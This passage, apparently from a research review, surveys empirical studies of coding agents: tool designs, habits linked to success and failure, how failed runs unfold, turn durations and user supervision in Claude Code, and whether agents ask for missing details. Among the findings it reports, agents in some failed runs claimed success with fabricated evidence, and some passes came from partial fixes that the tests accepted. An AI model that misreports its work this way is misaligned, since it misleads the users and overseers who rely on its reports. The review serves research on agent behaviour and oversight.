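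The two thinking tools had little effect even when the models used them. Scratchpad entries closely resembled the reasoning that the same models wrote without a scratchpad. Most runs with the hypothesis tracker recorded at most one hypothesis, and calls near the end usually updated its status, so agents seldom used the tool to compare competing explanations. Both tools only stored text, and a tool that supplied new information or enforced a different procedure might have more effect.

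The other designs changed how much the agents did in each step.

| | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Kimi K2.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per shell step, shell only | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Change in steps with small tools | −33% | +5% | +8% |
| Change in steps with Python only | −40% | −28% | −31% |
| Errors in using tools per run, shell only | 3.11 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Chance that nine attempts at a task all succeed, shell only | 2.0% | 26.6% | 25.2% |
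| The same chance with small tools | 9.4% | 28.0% | 28.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 often combined several operations in one shell command. With small tools, it had to do them one at a time, so it needed more steps. Python reduced the number of steps, because a single block of code can search, edit and test. Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5 read and wrote similar amounts of text overall in the two designs, so they did about as much work in fewer, larger steps. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote less, partly because it stopped rewriting whole files several times before running them.

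These savings did not come from new abilities. Xu and colleagues examined 100 of the Python actions and found that agents could already do 97 of them from the shell. The other three were broken code with an unclear purpose.

Small tools made all three models more consistent, and Qwen3-Coder gained the most. Its failed edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. But it named the wrong file or folder more often, 0.97 times per run instead of 0.52, perhaps because the small tools reported mistakes that the shell had not reported. Fewer errors are a plausible reason for the better consistency, though the experiment did not test this directly.

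The plain-language search tool led agents to look at a wider range of files. Their early searches with it varied more from run to run than the text patterns they used in the shell. Xu and colleagues counted a file as relevant if at least three successful runs in every design had read it. By this standard, Sonnet 4.5 found 64.3% of the relevant files with the search tool and 57.8% without it. But the share of its reading that was relevant fell from 91.9% to 81.6% with the tool, and the final code changes were hardly more varied than without it.

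All three models are older than the ones in the trajectory study, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models. The main results also held on 72 other tasks, which included adding features and debugging. On these, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5 again worked more consistently overall with small tools, read a wider variety of files with plain-language search, and generally needed fewer steps with Python.

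### When there is nothing to fix

All of these tasks involve changing code, so the agents' habits might be specific to repair. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) studied agents that could read files but not edit them or run tests. They ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B) in one harness on six software projects. The agents had to describe a project's architecture, infer its unstated requirements, trace how a feature works, or look for risks and badly written code. A run ended when the agent submitted its conclusion or reached a step limit.

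Two of the seven tools, one that reads a range of lines and one that outlines a file, accounted for 80.1% of all calls. All four models relied on them, so counting calls by tool shows little about how the models differ. Zhuo and Liu therefore looked at pairs of consecutive calls. For example, they classified reading two adjoining passages in a row as close reading, and requesting one outline after another as skimming.

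These sequences differed between models. GPT-4o did the most close reading, Qwen3.5 skimmed the most, DeepSeek-V3.2 relied heavily on outlines to navigate, and GPT-4.1 had a fairly even mix. They also varied by task, with tracing a feature leading to more close reading than describing an architecture did.

Zhuo and Liu then changed the instructions to see whether the profiles would persist. In one condition, they told the agents to base their conclusions on evidence from the project and to treat prior knowledge of it as a weak guide. The agents' movements through the code barely changed.

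In another condition, the agents had a budget of 12 steps, with reminders as it ran down. All four models took fewer steps and opened fewer files, but each adapted differently. GPT-4.1 replaced some of its close reading with note-taking, while Qwen3.5 skimmed less and more often went straight from an outline to the code. A model's profile can therefore change somewhat even when the tools and tasks stay the same.

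These two conditions, their combination and the runs without special instructions make up 384 of the study's 408 runs. In the other 24, a second model coached GPT-4.1. The coach could add hints to the tool results, or reject a conclusion and make the agent continue. With the coach, the average run grew from 18.8 to 48.1 steps. The agent worked much as it did without a coach until the point where an uncoached run would have ended. After that it mostly kept trying to finish, and attempted conclusions rose from 0.5 to 8.3 per run.

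The extra steps did not seem to help. Model judges rated 10 of the 24 uncoached conclusions as well supported by the evidence, but only three of the coached ones. These ratings are weak evidence, because the judges' scores for this quality did not correlate with a human's scores on a sample.

The study suggests that models have different working habits even when there is no code to fix, but its evidence is weaker than the trajectory study's evidence on repair. Zhuo and Liu ran each combination of model, project, task and instructions only once, so they could not compare repeated runs of the same agent, as Badertdinov and Golubev did. They also did not give the same models any repair tasks, so it is unclear whether a model that reads closely when explaining code also does so when fixing it.

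## Which working habits go with success and which with failure?

Coding agents do more of almost everything in failed runs, including reading, editing, testing and writing. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) found that the amount of reading and analysis predicted failure better than the number of lines changed. Hard tasks require more reading, so this doesn't mean that reading causes failure.

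### Reading compared with editing

Balepur and colleagues had a small language model sort tool calls into six types.

| Type | What the agent does | Share of calls in their runs |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | changes the program | 36% |
| Reading | views files or lines as they are | 22% |
| Analysing | works out how the code behaves or which parts depend on each other | 14% |
| Searching | looks for a name or a text pattern | 11% |
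| Testing | runs tests or checks the syntax | 8% |
| Other | anything else, such as installing packages | 9% |

They grouped reading and analysing code together as "understanding" it. They also counted tokens, assigning to each call its own text and the reasoning written just before it. The token counts are less reliable than the call counts, because an agent's reasoning about a file it has just read is assigned to its next call.

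They then applied this sorting to published runs of six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The runs were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked. For each measure, they fitted a separate logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that a run solves its task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + adjustment for the model + β × measure

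The adjustment allows for some models solving more tasks than others. Every β was negative, which means that runs of the same model were less likely to succeed when the measure was higher. The table shows the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is how much each measure improved the fit compared with knowing only the model, so a higher number means a better predictor.

| Measure | Improvement in fit |
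|---|---|
| Tokens for all tool calls | 224.3 |
| Number of reading and analysing calls | 183.6 |
| Number of all tool calls | 171.5 |
| Tokens for editing calls | 115.0 |
| Lines edited | 85.1 |
| Number of editing calls | 77.1 |
| Number of testing calls | 67.6 |
| Files edited | 14.9 |

None of these measures predicts failure well. The simple correlation with success was −0.20 for reading and analysing calls and −0.16 for lines edited. The regressions control for the model but not for the task. Agents did more reading, analysis, testing and editing on tasks that people had rated as harder, so these runs can't show which kind of work makes a task hard.

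To separate the effects of analysis and editing, Balepur and colleagues built artificial tasks whose size they could control. In one, the agent gets two blocks of code that do nearly the same calculation but are written differently. It must move the shared logic to one place and keep separate only the lines whose logic differs. As the blocks grew from 5 to 200 lines, the average accuracy of six agents, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, fell, and their calls to analyse code rose far more than their edits. Accuracy stayed stable in two other tasks that mainly required more editing, such as renaming more variables.

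The agents kept the program's behaviour intact in over 90% of cases. They mostly failed by leaving shared lines duplicated, and they did much better when told there was exactly one difference to find. This is good evidence that agents can struggle with code because it is hard to understand. But the experiment changed the tasks rather than the agents' habits, so it doesn't show that more reading would have helped.

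### Why failed runs are longer

A well-known finding about run length has the same problem. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer in every case, by 12.6% and 18.5% for SWE-agent, 31.0% and 82.5% for OpenHands, and 56.6% and 50.7% for Prometheus. The agents used different, older models. As Rombaut points out, OpenHands ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Prometheus ran DeepSeek-V3, so the differences between the agents' percentages may come from the model or the harness.

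Task difficulty alone could produce gaps of this size. In this invented example, two agents each attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. The number of steps depends on the agent and the task, but not on whether the run succeeds.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: steps per run | 20 | 60 |
| Agent A: tasks solved | 90 | 30 |
| Agent B: steps per run | 16 | 48 |
| Agent B: tasks solved | 60 | 10 |

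Agent A's successful runs average (90 × 20 + 30 × 60) / 120 = 30 steps. Its failed runs average (10 × 20 + 70 × 60) / 80 = 55 steps, which is 83% more. The failed runs are longer only because most of them were on hard tasks. Agent B shows the same pattern, averaging about 21 steps in successful runs and about 38 in failed ones.

Comparing runs on the same tasks removes the effect of difficulty but can confuse the effect of run length with differences between agents. On the hard tasks, the two agents' successful runs average 57 steps and their failed runs about 53, but only because the better agent also takes more steps.

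In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs of 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined eight harnesses with 14 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and nearly all of them attempted all 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

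Run length is therefore a poor sign of failure unless we know both the agent and the task. A better test would compare successful and failed runs of the same agent on the same task, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each combination.

### What the more successful agents do

Mehtiyev and Assunção also looked for habits that distinguish agents with high solve rates. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

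| Habit | Correlation with solve rate across the 19 agents |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Making more edits in the first ten steps | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on testing and other checks | +0.50 |

Claude 3 Opus typically started editing at once and solved 15% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step and solved more than 78%. Agents kept to their habits whether the required fix was small or large.

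Reading goes with failure in the study by Balepur and colleagues but with success in the one by Mehtiyev and Assunção. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Balepur and colleagues compared a model's runs on different tasks, and a model reads more when the task is hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same tasks, and the stronger agents read before editing. But those agents also have newer and more capable models, which may be why they succeed. One agent, Trae with the Doubao model, solved 78.5% of tasks while spending almost none of its steps on checks.

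Even for a single agent, the same habit can go with success in one harness and failure in another. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 126 combinations of model and harness. Runs with a lower rate of errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations, but less likely to in 48. Testing after a change also went with success in some combinations and failure in others. Ma and colleagues suggest that a long series of errors can mean in one harness that the agent is stuck, but in another that it is making steady repairs.

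Shorter runs were associated with success in at least 88% of combinations. Each comparison covers one agent's work on many tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain this result too.

### How a run goes wrong

Some of the extra length may still come from failure, because agents often continue after a serious mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They combined three harnesses with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model drafted notes on each run, and two people checked them and decided the final labels.

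The median length of the 1,184 failed runs was 27 steps. The error judged to have decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the point of no return, after which the agent never got back on track, at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In half of the runs, the agent had at most one step to recover between the error and the point of no return, but in 239 it had more than ten.

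In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

In 57.9% of decisive errors, the agent had the information it needed or could easily have got it. The most common kind of these errors was acting on an unchecked assumption (30.7%), followed by neglecting a stated requirement (14.9%). Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8% of decisive errors, and problems in the environment for most of the rest.

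Once a failed run could no longer be recovered, the agent stopped quickly in only 18% of cases. In 24%, it kept trying to fix the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success with fabricated evidence.

Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Among runs with these signals, agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a run with a serious error can succeed only if the agent corrects it. The successful and failed runs were also not matched by task.

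Failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to detect as they happen. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Its "yes" answers were right 82% of the time, but they caught at most 28.8% of the runs that were beyond recovery. *Strained Coherence* (2026) proposes a more specific warning sign, in which the agent states a conflict in its reasoning, such as a tool result that contradicts its plan, and then continues without resolving it.

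### Finding the right code but failing to fix it

Many failed runs reach the code that needs to change. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models, in three harnesses, with the accepted fix for each task. A failed run counted as reaching the right code if the agent edited at least half of the functions that the accepted fix changed.

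On SWE-bench Verified, this was true of 60% to 69% of failures for the five stronger models in two of the harnesses. The share was much lower on PolyBench Verified, a benchmark with four programming languages. The table shows where GPT-5's failed runs in SWE-agent went wrong.

| Problem | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Missed most of the files that needed changes | 6.7% | 18.8% |
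| Opened the files but missed most of the functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the functions but edited the wrong places | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but got the fix wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% |

Better reading might therefore help more on PolyBench, where GPT-5 often missed the relevant functions, than on SWE-bench Verified.

Kim and colleagues then examined 914 SWE-agent failures from the last group on SWE-bench Verified. In 39.7% of them, the agent lost its progress, which the researchers call coherence collapse. Usually it had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final version. But in 97 runs, it made an edit similar to the accepted fix and later overwrote or damaged it. In five of these, the edit was identical to the accepted fix and passed all the tests when the researchers restored it.

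Repeated editing without lasting progress was more common in longer runs, partly because a run needs at least three edits to count. Agents lost a nearly correct fix equally often in short and long runs.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found another reason agents fail even after finding the right file. All 19 agents failed twelve tasks in which the accepted fix changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten of the tasks it misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be. For example, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The accepted fix changed three lines in the code for saving, but the agent edited four files that deal with display.

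### Passing by luck

A run can also pass despite poor work. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,815 runs by eight models in OpenHands on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of routes to a solution. They scored every run on how well it matched these routes, and on whether the agent explored, edited and checked in a sensible order without needless repetition.

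Of the 1,136 runs that passed, 10.7% scored below a fixed threshold. Sahoo and colleagues call these "Lucky Passes" and sort them into five groups.

| What happened | Share of Lucky Passes |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 34.4% |
| A partial fix that the tests accepted | 33.6% |
| A short run without any checks | 15.6% |
| A valid but unusual solution | 12.3% |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 4.1% |

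The share of passing runs that were "lucky" ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky, often because it made a short fix without checking it.

"Lucky" is too strong a word for some of these runs. A valid but unusual solution may involve no luck, and an agent can skip the checks because the fix is obvious. Ten tasks also account for 63.1% of the Lucky Passes, so the label depends partly on the task. The study does show that some careless work gets through when runs are filtered by test results alone, as developers often do when choosing examples to train new models.

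### Does making an agent read or test more help?

None of these studies shows that making an agent read or test more raises its solve rate. Most of the evidence is correlational, and only some of it controls for task difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for difficulty by comparing agents on the same tasks, and Sahoo and colleagues did so by scoring each run against other runs on the same task. The SWE-bench regressions by Balepur and colleagues don't control for difficulty, and neither do the comparisons of successful and failed runs by Ma and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues.

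Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a direct experiment on test writing in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They first found that models that wrote tests more often did not tend to solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

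They then changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files, and compared each run with the same model's original run on the same task, which controls for the model and task difficulty. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. But the number of model calls or tokens changed substantially for three of the models.

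The experiment could have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points. It also concerned only new test files. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the result doesn't show that checking is useless.

The evidence on reading is less direct. When Xu and colleagues tested six tool designs, plain-language search led agents to look at a wider range of files, but solve rates stayed similar. Kim and colleagues instead tried to improve the agent's focus. They reran GPT-5 on 500 tasks and, whenever it opened a file that the accepted fix changed, told it that the file was relevant. This raised the solve rate by 4.6 percentage points, but the method requires knowing the fix in advance.

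In a version that could work in practice, a file was confirmed if at least three of six other models had also opened it. GPT-5 then solved 69.0% of tasks instead of 66.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). About half of the confirmed files were not part of the accepted fix. The agent solved 39 tasks that it had failed before, but failed 24 that it had previously solved.

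## How long does an agent work before it stops, and why does it stop?

On a benchmark, a coding agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. In everyday use, it can also stop to ask the user a question, and the user can interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the main public study of these stops, covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but at the peak in early January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

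### What turn duration measures

Turn duration is how long Claude works on a message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic uses it as a rough measure of autonomy, meaning how much an agent operates without human direction and oversight.

The measure has several faults, most of which Anthropic points out itself. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and subagents working in parallel also shorten a turn, so an agent can look less autonomous while doing just as much on its own. Faster output also shortens turns, and Anthropic had just released a mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast as usual. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns, and the mix of users keeps changing, so the figures give only the net result of all these influences.

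A long turn can also consist mostly of waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a report by a software analytics company on its customers' use of Claude Code in spring 2026, closely examines a small sample of the longest turns. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another checked on something every ten minutes without producing any output.

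The longest 0.1% of turns in the same data did produce more commits (saved sets of code changes). They averaged 0.404, about 20 times the 0.020 average for turns below the 90th percentile of length. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted about one minute, so the agents probably made fewer commits per minute in the long turns.

### How the longest turns changed

The median turn in Claude Code lasted between 40 and 55 seconds throughout the months Anthropic studied, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

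The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause. It suggests that regular users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The growth in users could lower the figure even if existing users kept the same habits. For example, if new users contributed half of all turns but none of the very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, so the cutoff would be lower. Anthropic did not test either explanation. The newsletter Latent Space saw a rebound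 in the same chart when Opus 4.6 came out, which would mean that new models have some effect.

Two later sources, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) and the Jellyfish report, give comparable figures. *SWE-chat* covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their agent logs. The *SWE-chat* durations below are only for the sessions that used Claude Code, about 69% of the total.

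| Claude Code turns | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 to February 2026 | January to September 2026 | spring 2026 |
| Users | all interactive users | open-source developers who publish their logs | companies that use Jellyfish |
| Median | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile | under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |

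These figures do not form a trend, because the users and methods differ. Jellyfish Research measures turns in whole minutes and adds one, so the shortest possible turn is one minute. Its figures also include idle time.

Within each dataset, there is little sign that the longest turns kept getting longer after January. Baumann and colleagues describe a median that held steady while the length of the longest turns fluctuated. Jellyfish credits Opus 4.7 with extending long runs, but its chart only partly supports this. The model's 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minute range of Opus 4.6.

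TraceLab's median turn lasts 38 seconds, close to Anthropic's, but its 99th percentile of nearly 44 minutes is far higher than Anthropic's data would suggest. Part of the gap may come from whether a turn includes the wait for a user to answer a question. According to the University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, which documents TraceLab's method, a turn includes time spent waiting for a tool. So it also includes the wait for an answer when Claude Code uses its question tool, whereas in Anthropic's data the question ends the turn.

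### How supervision changes with experience

Users can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that users move from the first approach towards the second as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets Claude act without manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

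People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, and so seldom needs to interrupt. Auto-approve removes that prompt, so the user has to interrupt to prevent the same mistake. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise Claude rather than stopped supervising it.

That is plausible, but so are other explanations. Anthropic itself mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people gradually turning off approval prompts that were then on by default.

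Heavy users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have preferred auto-approve from their first week. The two trends are also separate averages, so they do not show that the people who turned off approvals interrupted more. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have been watching closely or not at all.

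Anthropic found a related pattern among agents that other companies build on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each action becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The true shares may be lower, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

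### Who stops the agent

Anthropic also measured how often Claude stops to ask for clarification and how often users interrupt it, across 500,000 interactive sessions sorted by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. User interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly, and they were less frequent than Claude's stops for clarification.

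To find the reasons, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group similar cases. These were the most common groups.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other details for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
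| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements midway | 5% |

"Clarification" is a broad term here. Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, or 48% including choices between approaches. When Claude stops for a missing password, the request may already be clear. Users also interrupt Claude for different reasons. At least 14% of interruptions happened because the user had enough help or wanted to take over, which doesn't mean Claude had done anything wrong.

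In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted Claude in 4.5% of turns and Claude stopped to ask in about 3%, whereas in Anthropic's study Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted. They were surprised that Claude's rate was so much lower than in Anthropic's study, and they don't explain the difference.

A likely reason is the method of counting. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only uses of Claude Code's dedicated question tool. This would miss a question Claude writes at the end of an ordinary message, which a model reading the completed turn could recognise. The mix of work may also matter. Across all the agents in their data, 6.8% of turns included a question when the user wanted code written, restructured or connected to another system, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests. We therefore can't say in general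 whether Claude or the user stops the work more often.

It can also be hard to tell whether the user or the agent stopped the work. In the SWE-chat data, requests to approve a plan, which Claude Code makes in plan mode, are 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. In these cases the user interrupts while the agent is asking for approval, so the stop could be attributed to either.

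Most corrections come after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues used a small language model to label each message that followed a turn, and about 46% of these messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Half of all turns were either interrupted or followed by such a message. Both figures are approximate, because the model's labels matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. Even so, interruptions are clearly only a small part of how users steer an agent.

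### Does Claude ask when it is unsure?

Claude asks questions more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic suggests is a sign that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". A well-calibrated agent would ask only when it was likely to go wrong without an answer. Anthropic adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

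These caveats weaken the argument considerably. Complex tasks usually take more steps, so even an agent with no sense of its own uncertainty would ask questions more often on them. For example, an agent with a fixed 1% chance of asking a question at each step would ask in about 5% of turns that could run to five steps (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 18% of turns that could run to 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt, so length alone doesn't easily explain why Claude's questions increased faster than interruptions. Plan mode might explain it, since people probably use it more for large tasks and it gives the agent a natural point at which to consult them. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so Claude may ask more often on complex tasks because it has learned to ask about certain kinds of request, whether or not it would have got them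 wrong.

In almost a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, so Claude often carried on when it lacked something the user knew. Claude may have been unable to foresee some of these cases, because an agent can't ask about a fact it has no reason to suspect. To test calibration directly, researchers would need to know whether an answer was necessary and what Claude would have done without it. Logs of real use don't show this, but researchers can find out by running experiments that remove details from a task's instructions.

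Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that agents rarely ask and users often correct them, and suggest that agents' independence may be growing faster than their ability to judge when to ask for help. But their figures have a similar weakness, because frequent corrections don't prove that the agent should have asked more. A user who sees a finished page and asks for a different layout is correcting the agent, and may not have been able to describe the layout in advance.

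### Other companies' models and runs without a user

Anthropic's durations and interruption rates cover only its own models in interactive Claude Code sessions. Like its later study of expertise, they exclude automated scripts that run Claude Code without a user. SWE-chat includes sessions with Codex, Gemini CLI and other agents, but its rates of questions and interruptions are for Claude Code alone, to allow comparison with Anthropic's. It also often omits developers who abandoned the agent's work entirely, because logs are saved only with a commit.

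Anthropic can't measure how long agents outside Claude Code work before they stop, because it can't reliably link the tool calls they make through its public API into sessions. In a sample of 998,481 of these calls, software engineering accounted for nearly half, about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, agents that make many calls count for more in these figures.

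An agent working without a user may stop long before its time limit. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, agents worked alone from a file of instructions and had up to two hours per session. The median session lasted between 3.0 and 11.8 minutes in most settings, and 29.0 minutes with DeepSeek V4. The tasks were narrow, so these times are weak evidence of how long agents work on open-ended tasks.

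### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason it gives is that the longest turns have lengthened smoothly. If users let the same model work for longer without waiting for a new release, its abilities can't have been what kept the earlier turns short. That inference is reasonable, but turn durations don't show whether the longer runs produced good work.

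Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff could evidently step in less without getting worse results. However, models and tools also improved over those months, so staff may have stepped in less because the agents got better, rather than because staff began to use ability the agents already had. Claude also judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

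The argument also relies on the gap between Claude Code's turn durations and the evaluation group METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But METR's figure measures how long tasks take humans. An agent might finish a task that takes a human five hours in 20 minutes, so a 20-minute turn could already use all the ability METR measured.

Short turns are also weak evidence of unused ability because the request may have been small, as when someone asks what a function does and Claude answers in 30 seconds. Stronger evidence would be users stopping an agent that would have succeeded, or splitting up large tasks unnecessarily. Anthropic's figures don't identify such cases. A convincing test would give comparable users the same tasks with different amounts of supervision and compare the results.

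Human involvement also often seems useful. In the SWE-chat data, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code with those in which the agent and the developer both contributed. The median cost per 100 committed lines was $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly everything and $0.92 when both contributed. The code from the agent-written sessions also had about three times as many new security problems per line, according to an automatic scanner. People may use agents differently for different projects, so less human involvement may not be the cause of these gaps.

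People remain closely involved even at AI companies, which have early access to the strongest models and good reason to let them work alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated, but humans remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the news site Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

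The 88% is a share of code changes, so it can't be compared with turn durations or interruption rates. It would count a change that an agent made in an hour from a single instruction the same as one that an engineer corrected every minute. The figure is consistent with agents being able to work somewhat more independently than they do now, but it isn't evidence that they could already do most of this work without people.

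## Do agents ask when the instructions leave something out?

Coding agents seldom ask about missing details unless their instructions encourage it, although models differ greatly. To measure this, researchers remove details from a task and give them to a simulated user, a second language model that answers the agent's questions.

To do well when the instructions leave something out, an agent has to notice the gap, ask for the right information, and use the answer in its code. A failed task alone doesn't show which of these abilities the agent lacked.

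### An issue with its details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested all three abilities on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. These issues are written reports of bugs or missing features, and human reviewers had checked that each contains enough detail to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary that describes the general problem but omits the details needed to fix it.

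One of the shortened issues describes a method that fails when it receives bytes (raw data) instead of text, although a similar method accepts both. The issue doesn't name the failing method. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method failed and requested an example of the input. The simulated user replied that the method was Header.fromstring. The agent still had to find that method and make it accept bytes.

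GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files that needed changes. It was instructed to answer only from this material and, if the answer wasn't there, to reply that it didn't have the information.

Vague issues also occur naturally. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a review that judged 39% of the original SWE-bench issues too vague to tell what would count as a solution. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that their summaries contained less code and fewer error messages and reproduction steps than naturally vague issues did. The gaps in these summaries are therefore usually obvious, even when an agent doesn't notice them.

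### How often the agents asked

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested six models, all now old, in the OpenHands harness. The agents almost never asked questions when given the usual benchmark instructions, which don't mention asking them. This is weak evidence about their willingness to ask, because nobody was available to answer.

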